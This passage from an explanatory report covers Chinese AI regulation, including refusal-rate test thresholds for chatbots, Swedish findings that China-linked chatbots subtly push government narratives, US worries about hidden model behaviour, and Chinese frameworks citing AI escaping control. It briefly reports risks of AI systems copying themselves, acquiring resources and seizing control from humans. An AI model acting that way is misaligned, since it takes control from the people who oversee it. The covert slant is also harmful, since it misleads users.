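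FOI returned to investment screening in a new report for the Swedish defence ministry. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI maps how Chinese firms could sidestep EU investment screening* (2026), the researchers describe four ways Chinese companies could respond to tighter EU rules: circumvention, camouflage, cultivation and compromise. They believe that circumvention is very common, for instance through how a company structures an investment. They consider hidden ownership the least likely method, because the harm from exposure would usually outweigh the benefit of secrecy. "Very common" is their judgement, since the study is based on theory and not on a count of cases.

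The FOI researchers also warn that a Chinese company can gain influence without owning anything, for example when a European firm relies on it for software updates. A European company that builds its product on a Chinese AI model may be similarly dependent, although it can keep using a downloaded model if the developer stops supporting it.

### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

The Chinese state has published both ethical principles and binding rules for AI. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from an expert committee under the science ministry, resemble their Western counterparts. They call for human welfare, fairness, privacy, controllability, responsibility and better knowledge of ethics. Controllability includes the freedom to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction at any time and to shut a system down. The norms carry no penalties of their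 own.

The binding rules are more political. Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also forbids discrimination and requires respect for privacy and intellectual property, rules that would be familiar to a European regulator. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching publicly.

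A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these principles into a test. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of those acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. Another set of at least 500 questions covers subjects such as China's political system, culture, ethnic groups and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. A chatbot therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China, and has to give answers that are acceptable to the authorities.

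The measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese company could in principle train a different model for Europeans, but that would cost money, and the version that passed the exam already exists.

### Chinese chatbots in European hands

In February 2026, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign disinformation, published *Guided Intelligence*, a report on tests of China-linked chatbots in several languages. It reports that the chatbots can subtly promote the Chinese government's narratives. The effect extends beyond taboo subjects to religion, culture, China's role in the world and the principles of international relations. This is much what one would expect from a standard that counts evasion as a failure on so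 many ordinary topics, though other causes are possible. For example, a model trained mostly on Chinese state media coverage of a subject will probably sound like that coverage even if nobody intended it.

The agency's summary describes this pattern but does not give the share of slanted answers or compare the chatbots with American or European ones. The comparison would matter because every model reflects the texts it was trained on and the people who trained it, though China differs in that the law prescribes the direction of the slant.

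How much of the slant reaches European users depends on how they get the model. People who use the developer's own app get the trained model and any filter the company adds. A firm that downloads the weights avoids the filter but keeps whatever was built into the model through training, and testing showed that developers often struggle to remove it. The agency sees a transparency problem under the EU's AI Act, because customers of a European product may not know that it runs on a Chinese model.

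It also documents cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local versions of Chinese models restrict content about rights. Other governments can evidently find the controls useful, and in those cases Beijing may not need to ask for the restrictions.

The House committees are more alarmed. They describe the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy, supported by state policy and state capital, to make the world dependent on them, and they compare it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. The two chairmen are Republicans who want an American alternative. Their comparison is weak in one respect, because a telecoms operator needs its supplier for years of maintenance, while the owner of a downloaded model can inspect, modify or replace it. As the committees warn, the model can still contain behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They also found that much of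 the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track. The same would be true in Europe, since a company can download a model without telling anyone.

### Beijing's fear of losing control

Chinese officials are also concerned about AI safety in a sense Western researchers would recognise. Colliander (2026), in *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid, reports that China's safety frameworks have for two years included the danger of AI escaping human control. The first *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, lists the risk that future systems could acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The framework is guidance for developers and officials and is not legally binding.

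Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of a different danger in a signed article that Colliander describes. Writing in the internet regulator's magazine, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A security minister would have reason to warn about powerful American models even if he thought no AI would ever escape anyone's control, so the frameworks are better evidence than Chen's article that Beijing takes loss of control seriously.

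That concern rarely appears in the military literature. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or to the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. They also found no articles on making military AI "politically reliable", perhaps because PLA authors take it for granted. The RAND researchers suggest that officials or non-government experts from the United States and China discuss the risks of uncontrolled AI and escalation.
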